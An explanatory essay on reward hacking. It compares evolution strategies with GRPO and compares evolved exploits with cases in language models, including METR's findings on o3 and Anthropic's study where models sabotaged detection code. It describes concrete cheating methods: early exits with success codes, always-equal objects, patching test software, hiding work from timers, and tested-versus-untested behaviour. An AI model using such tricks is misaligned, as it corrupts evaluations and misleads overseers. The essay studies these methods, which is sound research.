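Evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO, a policy gradient method, can be compared more closely on language models because both can start from the same pretrained network and use the same measured reward. Both can respond to a loophole in that reward, but they may find it at different rates and change the rest of the model differently.

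### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues tried a reward that almost invites hacking. They took Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and rewarded it only for the length of its answers. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, s, and scored the model's answer, y, as

R = −|length(y) − length(s)|

where length counts characters. The content of the answer makes no difference.

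One of the two training questions asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The stored answer to the penguin question was "No". By the question's logic it should be "Yes", but under this reward the mistake only changes the target length from three characters to two. Any two characters earn the full reward for that question. This is a flaw in the score, not an unmodelled channel, because the program computes the formula exactly as written.

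Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations. GRPO sampled 30 answers per question, and ES used 30 noisy copies of the model. GRPO could include a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, with weight β, but ES had no such penalty. The researchers then tested the trained models on eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 20 answers to each.

With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to reply with a few nonsensical symbols. Heavier penalties prevented this, and ES never did it. The table covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means a perfect match in length, and 0 means a miss of 2,000 characters.

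| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

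Qiu and colleagues excluded models that hacked the reward from these averages, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO models that did not. This may explain why the KL divergence is lower with no penalty than with a small one, even though a penalty should reduce it.

Because of the exclusion, we also don't know how much reward the hacked models earned. A score of 0.919 still means missing the target length by about 160 characters on average, when the targets are words such as "Paris" and "Red". A model that answered every question with a few symbols would score almost 1. If the hacked GRPO models came close to that, ES avoided the hack partly by raising the reward less, and we can't tell from the averages what it would do if trained to a higher reward.

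Reward varied less between runs with ES than with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues report that it varied 15.5 times as much with GRPO, but this ratio compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. Between the highest-scoring setting of each method, the ratio is about five.

The table shows no hacking in eight runs of ES, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 37%. The experiment also used only one model and one very artificial task, so it can't support the paper's general claim that ES is "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking.

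### Two explanations for the missing hacks

Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons why ES avoided the loophole. The simpler one is that GRPO picks each token of an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so every token is another chance to find a symbol that happens to score well.

Suppose the original model begins an answer with an odd symbol once in 10,000 tries. With 30 answers per question and 1,000 iterations, GRPO would sample the symbol about three times for each question, even if training didn't change how often the model produced it. The ES runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the symbol would appear only if the noise in the weights made it the most likely one.

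This is a difference in variation, and it doesn't come from ES itself. Running ES with randomly sampled answers would test this. If nonsense then appeared, greedy decoding would explain much of the original result.

The other explanation is that ES optimises a distribution of solutions, so it gains little from a hacked solution whose neighbours score badly. This gives less protection the more of those neighbours also score well through the same exploit.

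Averaging the score over noisy copies removes most of the gain from a narrow exploit but little of the gain from a broad one. For example, an exploit might add 10 to the score whenever a single parameter lies within some range centred on its present value. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the range is 0.01σ wide, about 0.4% of noisy copies land in it, and the exploit adds only 0.04 to the average score. If the range is 4σ wide, about 95% of copies land in it, and the exploit adds about 9.5.

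A broad exploit can also attract ES from a distance. If both ranges are centred 3σ away, the narrow exploit adds about 0.0004 and the broad one about 1.6.

The experiment didn't measure how wide the nonsense solution was, but there is some reason to suspect that it is wide. When ES adds noise of 0.001 to each of seven billion weights, every copy is roughly 84 away from the central model (0.001 times the square root of seven billion). The copies still answer questions well enough for ES to learn from them, so ordinary language ability survives noise of this size. A habit of replying with one symbol might survive it too, since it requires much less of the network.

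A direct test would be to make many copies of a GRPO model that produces nonsense, add noise of the size ES uses to each, and count how many still produce nonsense. If most do, the width explanation fails for this exploit.

Researchers also disagree about whether ES finds broad solutions in language models. The humanoid walkers trained by ES tolerated noise in their weights, as the explanation predicts. But *ESSAM* argues that plain ES tends to drive language models towards sharp optima, where a small change in the weights greatly reduces accuracy. It proposes a method that first moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the reward, computes an ES update there, and then applies that update to the original weights.

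On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy from 75.97% with plain ES to 78.27%, close to GRPO's 78.34%. The gain is only indirect evidence that plain ES had settled on a sharp optimum, because accuracy does not measure how wide an optimum is.

### Different results on the same task

Qiu and colleagues also compared the methods on Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. On all seven models, ES beat every version of reinforcement learning they tried.

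In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES code on two of those models and got a different ranking.

| Model and study | ES | Best GRPO-type result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
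| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Part of the difference may come from measurement, since Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point in training. They also mention differences in GRPO's implementation and settings. GRPO's score on the same small Llama model was about two and a half times as high in one laboratory as in the other, a far larger gap than the one between ES and GRPO in the original study.

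If accuracy depends this much on how a team sets up GRPO, the rate of hacking probably does too. Deng and colleagues' coding runs were similarly sensitive to the training settings. The case for ES would be much stronger if another group replicated the length experiment with its own GRPO set-up, but no one seems to have done so. The later comparisons use tasks with checkable answers, so they are better evidence about accuracy, forgetting and variety than about reward hacking.

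### Large updates and a random walk

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used ES and GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty so that neither method had one. When they trained a separate model for each task, 300 iterations of ES gave accuracy 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher than GRPO on all four.

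They then trained one model on the tasks in sequence, with 100 ES iterations for each, and measured how far the weights had moved from the original (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did.

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Moving the model's four billion weights in most directions barely changes the reward. A policy gradient has almost no slope to follow in those directions, but ES still drifts along them because it averages only a few noise vectors and their random parts don't cancel completely.

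Dividing the scores by their spread makes this worse, because even small accidental differences between copies then produce a full-sized update. For a weight that has no effect on the reward, the change in one update is random, with variance α²/N, where α is the step size and N the number of copies. Variances add up over T updates and over d weights, so the expected squared distance is

α² · T · d / N

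Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With T = 100 and d = 4 billion, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. The next table compares this prediction with their measurements.

| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
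| Reading questions | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction assumes that no weight affects the reward, yet it is within 1% of every measurement. Nearly all of the distance is therefore noise that ES did not average out. Useful learning also contributes to the distance, but too little to noticeably change the total.

According to the formula, using four times as many copies would halve the drift but take four times the compute per update. Stopping after a quarter as many updates would also halve it.

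The drift resembles the neutral changes in Thompson's population. It might likewise bring new exploits within reach of ES, but these experiments didn't test whether it does.

The ES and GRPO updates were also almost at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.0001. ES moved a distance of 87 in total but only about 0.009 (87 × 0.0001) in GRPO's direction, less than 1% of the distance GRPO moved. ES reached similar accuracy by changing the network in other ways, rather than by finding GRPO's solution and adding noise to it.

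Even so, the two solutions were connected. Hoy and colleagues mixed the final weights of both models in different proportions, and accuracy never collapsed. Some mixtures did better than either model. The solutions were therefore not separate peaks on these tasks, where both methods were learning to give correct answers. A hacked model and a sound one may not connect as smoothly.

### Forgetting

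A large change with little effect on the training reward may still affect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling with further training, to about 10% below its best. GRPO's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

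Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of the ES updates. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES altered nearly all of them. The random-walk formula is consistent with the timing of the forgetting, because the distance keeps growing with T after the reward has stopped improving. But the forgetting result comes from one model, one training task and one test of older abilities.

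Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results across their four tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES raised accuracy from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO ended at 78.4%.

Their results also qualify the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues reported for ES. After training on Countdown alone, ES changed the model's answers to Countdown problems less than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38. But ES affected the other tasks more. Over the whole sequence, the average change on tasks not being trained was 53% of the change on the trained task with ES and 23% with GRPO. The ES figure varied a lot between the three runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

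Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, agree that ES moves the weights much further than gradient training does (40.7 to 44.1 times as far in their experiments), but doubt that this must cause forgetting. They reset every weight that ES had changed by 0.0015 or less to its original value. This undid 78% to 93% of the changes, depending on the model, and accuracy on the training task stayed broadly the same.

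The changes that mattered were mostly among the larger ones, and the largest were concentrated in the normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers. Hoy and colleagues had found that these weights depart from the random walk. The two results are consistent, since weights that affect the reward should behave differently from those that only drift.

Ba and colleagues also tested abilities outside the training task. They found that these abilities usually stayed largely intact after ES training, and were sometimes better preserved than after GRPO. They suggest that the model in Abdi's experiment had overfitted its training set of only 200 examples.

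That may be part of the explanation, but Hoy and colleagues' experiment suggests it isn't the whole explanation. They also used 200 examples per task and saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately, yet accuracy on MMLU still fell as they trained on the tasks in sequence. To separate the two causes, a team could run ES for the same number of updates on 200 examples and on several thousand. The random walk should be about equally long in both runs, so any difference in forgetting would have to come from the data.

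A model trained by ES could therefore pass a test for the expected reward-hacking exploit and still have changed in ways nobody was checking. Damage from random drift earns no reward, so it isn't reward hacking, but it can be just as unwelcome to the user.

### Variety in the answers

ES seems to leave a model with a wider range of answers than GRPO does. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@32 is almost 100%, while the second's is still 50%.

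Policy gradients can push a model towards the second pattern, because making rewarded answers more likely leaves less probability for everything else, including rare correct answers. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, GRPO gained more on pass@1 and ES did better on pass@16 and pass@32. After training on school mathematics, for example, Llama-3.2-3B had these averages over six tasks:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
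|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

ES had a smaller advantage in other experiments. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised average pass@32 only from 83.0% to 83.1% and slightly lowered pass@1. With another model and a harder training set, GRPO also improved pass@32, though less than ES did.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two answers per problem and did better with more. Qiu is a co-author, so this isn't independent support for his earlier work, but Ba's separate group reached a similar conclusion. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues compared models they had trained with ES to models other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, so other differences in training may have contributed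 to the results.

A wider range of answers can preserve exploits along with correct solutions. Once a policy gradient has found a loophole that scores higher than a correct solution, the same narrowing can make nearly every answer use it, which is bad but easy to notice. A model with more variety might use the loophole in only 1% of its answers. If someone then samples 32 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is more than a one-in-four chance that at least one uses the loophole, and the selection will favour it.

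### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. It resembles a single generation of evolution without inheritance, because the model's weights never change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared it with policy-gradient training on the same reward model, a network that learns to score answers from recorded preferences. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and they treated its scores as the true ones.

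They described how far each method had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve to the true score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, unrelated to the step size and penalty weight above. Both curves rise at first, because a better score from the reward model also means better answers, and later fall, because the search exploits the reward model's errors. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

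Best-of-n has a natural limit on how far it can go. If no two answers tie, its KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 answers, this gives d ≈ 1.35, and with 1,000 answers, d ≈ 2.43, so sampling about 60 times as many answers less than doubles the distance. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the model the last one produced.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test ES, so we can't predict its behaviour from their curves. But the difference between the two formulas shows that different methods can produce different amounts of exploitation at the same KL divergence. The low KL divergence of ES in the length experiment is therefore weak evidence that ES is safer. Within GRPO, the setting with the highest KL divergence in Qiu's table, β = 0.0167, produced no nonsense, while settings with lighter penalties sometimes did.

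## Evolved exploits as analogues for reward hacking

The exploits found by evolution and by language models are most alike in automatic programming, where both have written programs to pass a test. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Candidates that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project the fitness function limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

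A third fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and without them the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. Random variation opened this channel without help from selection, because the program that deleted the files scored no better than its rivals.

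### Language models in the same loop

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Language models proposed kernels, and an evolutionary loop kept the fast ones that passed a correctness check as examples for the next round. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions, but one user soon measured a kernel as about three times slower.

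The unmodelled channel was leftover memory. The checking program ran the standard version first, and the new kernel's output could be stored in memory that still held the standard version's answer. A kernel could therefore pass without computing the answer itself. When a user ran the kernel first, it failed the check. Sakana acknowledged that a memory exploit had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

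The exploit in this case probably arose mainly through selection. Failing to fill in an output is an ordinary programming mistake, and a language model can make it without intending to cheat. A loop that rewards speed then keeps the mistake, because skipping the computation saves time. Gradient updates played no part, since the loop changed the kernels but not the models' weights.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that does change a language model's weights. It trains the model with GRPO to write kernels, using measured speed as the reward. A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at once, but the timer measured only the main stream. Some kernels moved their work to another stream, so the timer stopped before the work had finished.

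In the first version of the system, 82 of the 250 kernels used this loophole, and the average speedup appeared to be about 18x. After the developers corrected the timing, the average was about 3x. GenProg's sleeping programs used a similar channel, since in both cases the measurement covered only part of what the designers wanted to limit.

Prior knowledge and gradient updates both seem to have contributed. Using extra streams is a standard technique, so the pretraining data almost certainly included it, and the updates then reinforced it because it raised the measured reward. The developers also found programs that stored old results and returned them, and others that shrank the problem by changing its settings.

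AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, pairs language models with evolutionary selection to write programs for mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was good at finding flaws in the programs that checked its answers. One task was to arrange points so that certain distances between them were equal. The checker allowed a tiny numerical error, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so that the differences between the distances were smaller than that error.

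Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at a single point, so the physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The search then found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

It is harder to say which process found AlphaEvolve's exploit. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so gradient updates to the model did not find it. But AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that run their own numerical search, and such a search can push points together without the language model proposing it. Selection among programs would then favour those whose searches did this best. A checker that uses exact arithmetic, or assumes the worst about any uncertain measurement, closes the channel.

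### What people infer from the old cases

Lehman and colleagues connect their work to AI safety by presenting their stories of badly chosen fitness functions as concrete examples of reward hacking. They suggest that working with digital evolution could help people develop intuitions about incentives. They report that researchers get better with experience at predicting what a fitness function will produce, although a new simulator can still surprise them.

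They also describe how people try to fix a flawed score in practice. Krcah wanted virtual creatures to jump, so he first rewarded the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity. Some creatures grew into tall towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping.

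Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collect about 60 examples of systems that satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended result. One robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, in which they include the choice of training environment, and not a fault in the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

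Krakovna and colleagues use this broad definition to argue that the older examples, such as bugs in physics simulators, are relevant to systems working in the real world, where there is no simulator. They regard such a bug as one case of a false assumption that the designer never thought to state. A system that directs traffic could likewise exploit a security hole in the road network's software if its designers had assumed there were none.

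They also expect the problem to get worse as algorithms become more capable. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a stronger one would find, and settle on something close to the intended solution instead. The designer can therefore see good behaviour for years from a faulty specification.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the evolved radio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Now!*, from How We Get To Next, bases a much larger argument on it. The article treats the circuit's use of nearby computers as a small example of a machine escaping the limits its designers set, and suggests that a far more capable system might take over the stock market or the internet in the same way. It also predicts that the first superintelligent machine will probably come from an evolutionary algorithm.

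The radio's signal was weak and unsteady, although How We Get To Next describes it as a reliable wave much like the output of an engineered oscillator. The radio is good evidence that a search can use equipment nobody counted as part of the experiment. But it doesn't show that the search can plan, and the circuit could use the computers only by amplifying their noise.

### Objections about biological evolution

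Critics of evolutionary analogies mostly target a different argument. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the idea that AI abilities will suddenly outpace our methods of control, as human abilities once outpaced genetic evolution. In that analogy, evolution is a slow outer process that built a much faster inner one, the learning brain.

Pope replies that the human leap had a cause specific to evolution. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. In most animals, nearly everything learned is then lost at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers don't delete billions of steps of learning for every step of an outer search, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

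Another common argument is that evolution failed to make us want what it selected for, since people want many things besides having descendants, and that training may fail in the same way. Pope objects that each person learns afresh, so a prehistoric human and a modern one are more like two separate training runs than like one brain trained in the ancestral environment and then released into a modern one.

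These objections don't affect the narrower claim that a search acting on a measured score can exploit whatever raises the score. Thompson's circuit did not learn during its lifetime, and GenProg's programs had no culture. The claim doesn't depend on brains, genes or descendants, because an empty list passes the sorting test whatever kind of search produces it.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, just as they designed all the well-known learning algorithms. He rejects the view that an automated search will invent the whole algorithm and leave its programmers with no idea how it works. In his preferred comparison, the human genome corresponds to the program code, a person's lifetime of learning to training,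 and evolution to the engineers.

Byrnes thinks automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they take a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles. This is a serious objection to the forecast in How We Get To Next. Language models so far fit Byrnes's description better than the forecast, because people wrote the procedure that trains them.

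But his argument still allows for exploits in the trained model, since he also describes that model as the product of an automated search. In Byrnes's example, people write the code that trains a program to play Pac-Man, and training produces the player. If the game has a bug that gives extra points, the player may learn to use it. His comparison with lifetime learning also allows for reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and may copy someone else's.

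Pope does end by saying that he is sceptical by default of any evolutionary analogy about AI alignment. He proposes that we stop citing an evolutionary event if we know what caused it and that cause is absent from AI development. For example, he imagines a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers, which don't do this, can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

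In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that this standard would rule out most arguments from analogy, since the mechanisms rarely match exactly. A comment under the post defends the landmine example as two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes. The disagreement matters a lot for forecasts of sudden leaps in ability, but for exploits we can check the mechanism directly.

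In CUDA-L1, the measured speed depended on where a kernel sent its work. The sampled kernels differed in where they sent it, hiding work from the timer raised the reward, and the updates made kernels that did so more common. This meets the same conditions of reach, variation, signal and retention that apply to an evolutionary search. For reinforcement learning from measured reward, the analogy therefore passes Pope's test. It fails for backpropagation when the channel lies outside the operations the program differentiates, as rounding does.

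### Reward hacking in frontier models

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, counted cases of cheating in its own tests for *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It looked closely at o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that year. The tests came from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks where the goal is often to get the best possible score, and HCAST, which covers a broader range of software work.

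| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench, all tasks | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| RE-Bench, speeding up a training script | 21 of 21 | 100% |

The task in the last row accounts for more than half of the RE-Bench cases. Without that task, the rate is 18 in 107, or about 17%. An overall rate of reward hacking therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model.

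That task asked for a faster version of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing its result. METR describes o3 copying a finished reference model instead of doing the training. In another task, which asked for a fast kernel, o3's program searched the scoring program's active functions for the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. The kernel program thus combined channels like those in the Sakana and CUDA-L1 cases.

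Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do honestly. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, posted in June 2026, depends on how METR scores cheating, and METR does not treat the figures as robust.

How METR scores cheating can change a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person four hours. It solves four properly, passes two by cheating and fails four. Counting the cheating as success gives a 60% pass rate and a horizon above four hours, while counting it as failure gives 40% and a horizon below four hours. If METR discarded the two runs, the model would pass four of eight, and its horizon would be exactly four hours. But discarding them assumes that the model would have done about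 as well on those tasks as on the others, and it may have cheated because they were harder.

Counts like these measure how often a model cheats, but not how learning to cheat affects the rest of its behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of several ways to cheat on programming tests, either through further training on invented documents or through instructions in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

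The models learned to cheat on programming tasks by methods such as ending the program before the tests ran, with a code that indicated success, returning an object that is treated as equal to anything the test compares it with, and changing the testing software so that it reported every test as passed. As cheating became common, the models also began to misbehave on evaluations that had nothing to do with passing programming tasks.

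When the researchers asked a model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When asked about its goals, a model often gave a harmless answer while privately reasoning about hiding its real aims. The models also cooperated with imaginary criminals. The researchers had not trained them to do any of these things.

Safety training on ordinary conversations made the models behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when they worked as agents, using tools to carry out a task. Telling the models in the reinforcement learning prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. They still cheated, but their wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The developers call this technique inoculation prompting.

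The experiment is good evidence that learning to cheat can cause broader problems. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the methods of cheating and chose tasks where those methods worked.

### A flawed score

The old cases are a good guide to the new ones in that both depend on a flawed score. GenProg's users tested whether a list was in order but forgot to test whether it contained the right numbers. The Anthropic models ended their programs early because the tests relied on a success code that the program itself could send. In both cases, the tests failed to check for something that an honest programmer would have done anyway.

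Lehman and colleagues say that people wrote GenProg's tests with human programmers in mind. A person asked to repair a sorting program is unlikely to submit one that returns nothing, so the test's author had little reason to check for that. This explanation is more useful than a general warning that scores can be wrong, because it gives test authors something specific to check, namely whether empty, unfinished or absurd answers would pass.

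It seems we didn't need evolution to learn the general lesson. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise it, already predicts this, and Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification, whichever algorithm exploits it. The evolved cases add detailed examples, and the people who wrote the kernel tests could have used several of them as a checklist.

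### Access to the scorer

The old cases also give reason to expect that a candidate will exploit its access to the machinery that scores it. GenProg's program could delete the target files because it ran with permission to do so, and Sakana's kernels could reach the answer because they shared memory with the program that had computed it. The radio worked because the circuit was in the same room as computers. Scoring candidates on a separate machine, or using files they cannot change, would block some of these channels under any search method.

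Access to the scoring code matters more for a language model than for evolutionary search, because the model can read the code. GenProg would have found the empty list just as easily with the test code hidden. METR points out that o3 could usually see the complete scoring code in RE-Bench but not in HCAST, and the model cheated about 40 times as often in RE-Bench. Someone who reasoned only from evolved exploits would underestimate the effect of showing a model how the scorer works.

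But the figures don't isolate that effect, because RE-Bench tasks also reward ever higher scores and differ from HCAST tasks in other ways. Running the same tasks with the scoring code hidden in half the runs would give a better estimate. Hiding the code may help less during training than during a test, because a policy gradient can reinforce an exploit found by chance even if the model has never read the scoring code.

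A capable agent may also have access to far more than the machine that scores it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### The route to the exploit

Evolved exploits are a poor guide to how quickly a language model will find a loophole, because pretraining can enable the model to produce a complete exploit on its first attempt. A designer who plans to stop training when gradual progress towards an exploit appears may therefore get no warning.

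The contrast depends partly on the encoding. Even GenProg could reach some exploits in very few steps, because program code already contains instructions for powerful actions such as deleting a file. The encoding also mattered in a 1997 class at the University of Texas, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an endless board. One player, evolved as a neural network, learned to make its first move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Lehman and colleagues explain that the network's unusual move encoding made such distant moves possible.

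A language model can also work out an exploit within a single attempt by inspecting files and trying ideas before it answers. o3's search through the scoring program looks more like this than like a chance mutation, although prior knowledge of Python must have helped.

The best defence of the analogy is that discovering an exploit is only part of the process. In CUDA-L1, training still had to turn an occasional trick into a common one, as selection does. Chance can produce the first example in gradient training too, as it probably did when GRPO-trained models learned to answer with a few nonsensical symbols in the experiment on short answers. The old cases are therefore better evidence of what happens after an exploit first earns a reward than of when it will first earn one.

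### Knowing that the act is unintended

Unlike an evolved circuit, a language model often contains a description of what its designer wanted, because it has been given the instructions and trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by them. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no in all ten trials. These answers make the cheating harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, and the older evolutionary cases give no reason to expect them.

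The model gave this answer after it had cheated, so the answer doesn't prove that it had the user's wishes in mind at the time. People can also recognise a mistake when somebody points it out. But in METR's test, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way had little effect on how often it cheated, which counts against the idea that the instructions were merely unclear.

Behaviour alone is not enough to infer knowledge, as one of the best examples of an evolved exploit shows. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them reproduce faster. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

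Lehman and colleagues explain that the test environment always used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop reproducing, so they appeared harmless in the test and reproduced quickly outside it. This response could evolve because organisms that had it survived more often. It looks like deliberate deception, but no organism needed any idea of a test or an experimenter.

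Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms responded by performing the tasks that sped up reproduction only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability q, independently in the test and afterwards. It has to hold back in the test and perform later, which happens with probability

q(1 − q)

This is largest when q is one half, in which case a quarter of these organisms pass the test and then gain the advantage. An organism that always performs the task never passes. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

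The evolved case therefore predicts that a search can produce behaviour that changes under testing, even without understanding, but not that a model will be able to describe what it is doing or that words could change the result. Inoculation prompting works by changing what the model takes the act to mean, whereas no wording could have affected Thompson's circuit.

### Transfer to new tasks

Most evolved exploits work only on the task that produced them. In another experiment from the anthology, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored almost all their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to reverse its response to the last reward. The trick stopped working when the researchers randomized the order.

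This gives no reason to expect that a network that has learned one exploit might misbehave on other tasks, as the Anthropic models did. The analogy fails badly here because each evolutionary search produced a specialist, whereas one language model uses the same weights to write programs, answer questions and assist with research. Changes that make it cheat at one task can therefore affect the others.

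Pope's rule for such effects is that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Cheating on a programming test and sabotaging safety research don't look very similar, which counts against a narrow reading of the rule. But the result of inoculation prompting fits a broader reading. If the model treats cheating as permitted, learning to cheat is less like learning to betray its user, and it leads to less misbehavior in other situations.

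One defence of the analogy is that no one gave the evolved systems a second task. A circuit with 1,800 bits and one output had little opportunity to show a general habit. The researchers in the Anthropic experiment also introduced the cheating methods on purpose, so the spread might be weaker when a model finds a loophole by itself. Even so, the record of evolved systems gave no reason to expect the spread, because almost none of those systems could have shown it.

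### Changed conditions

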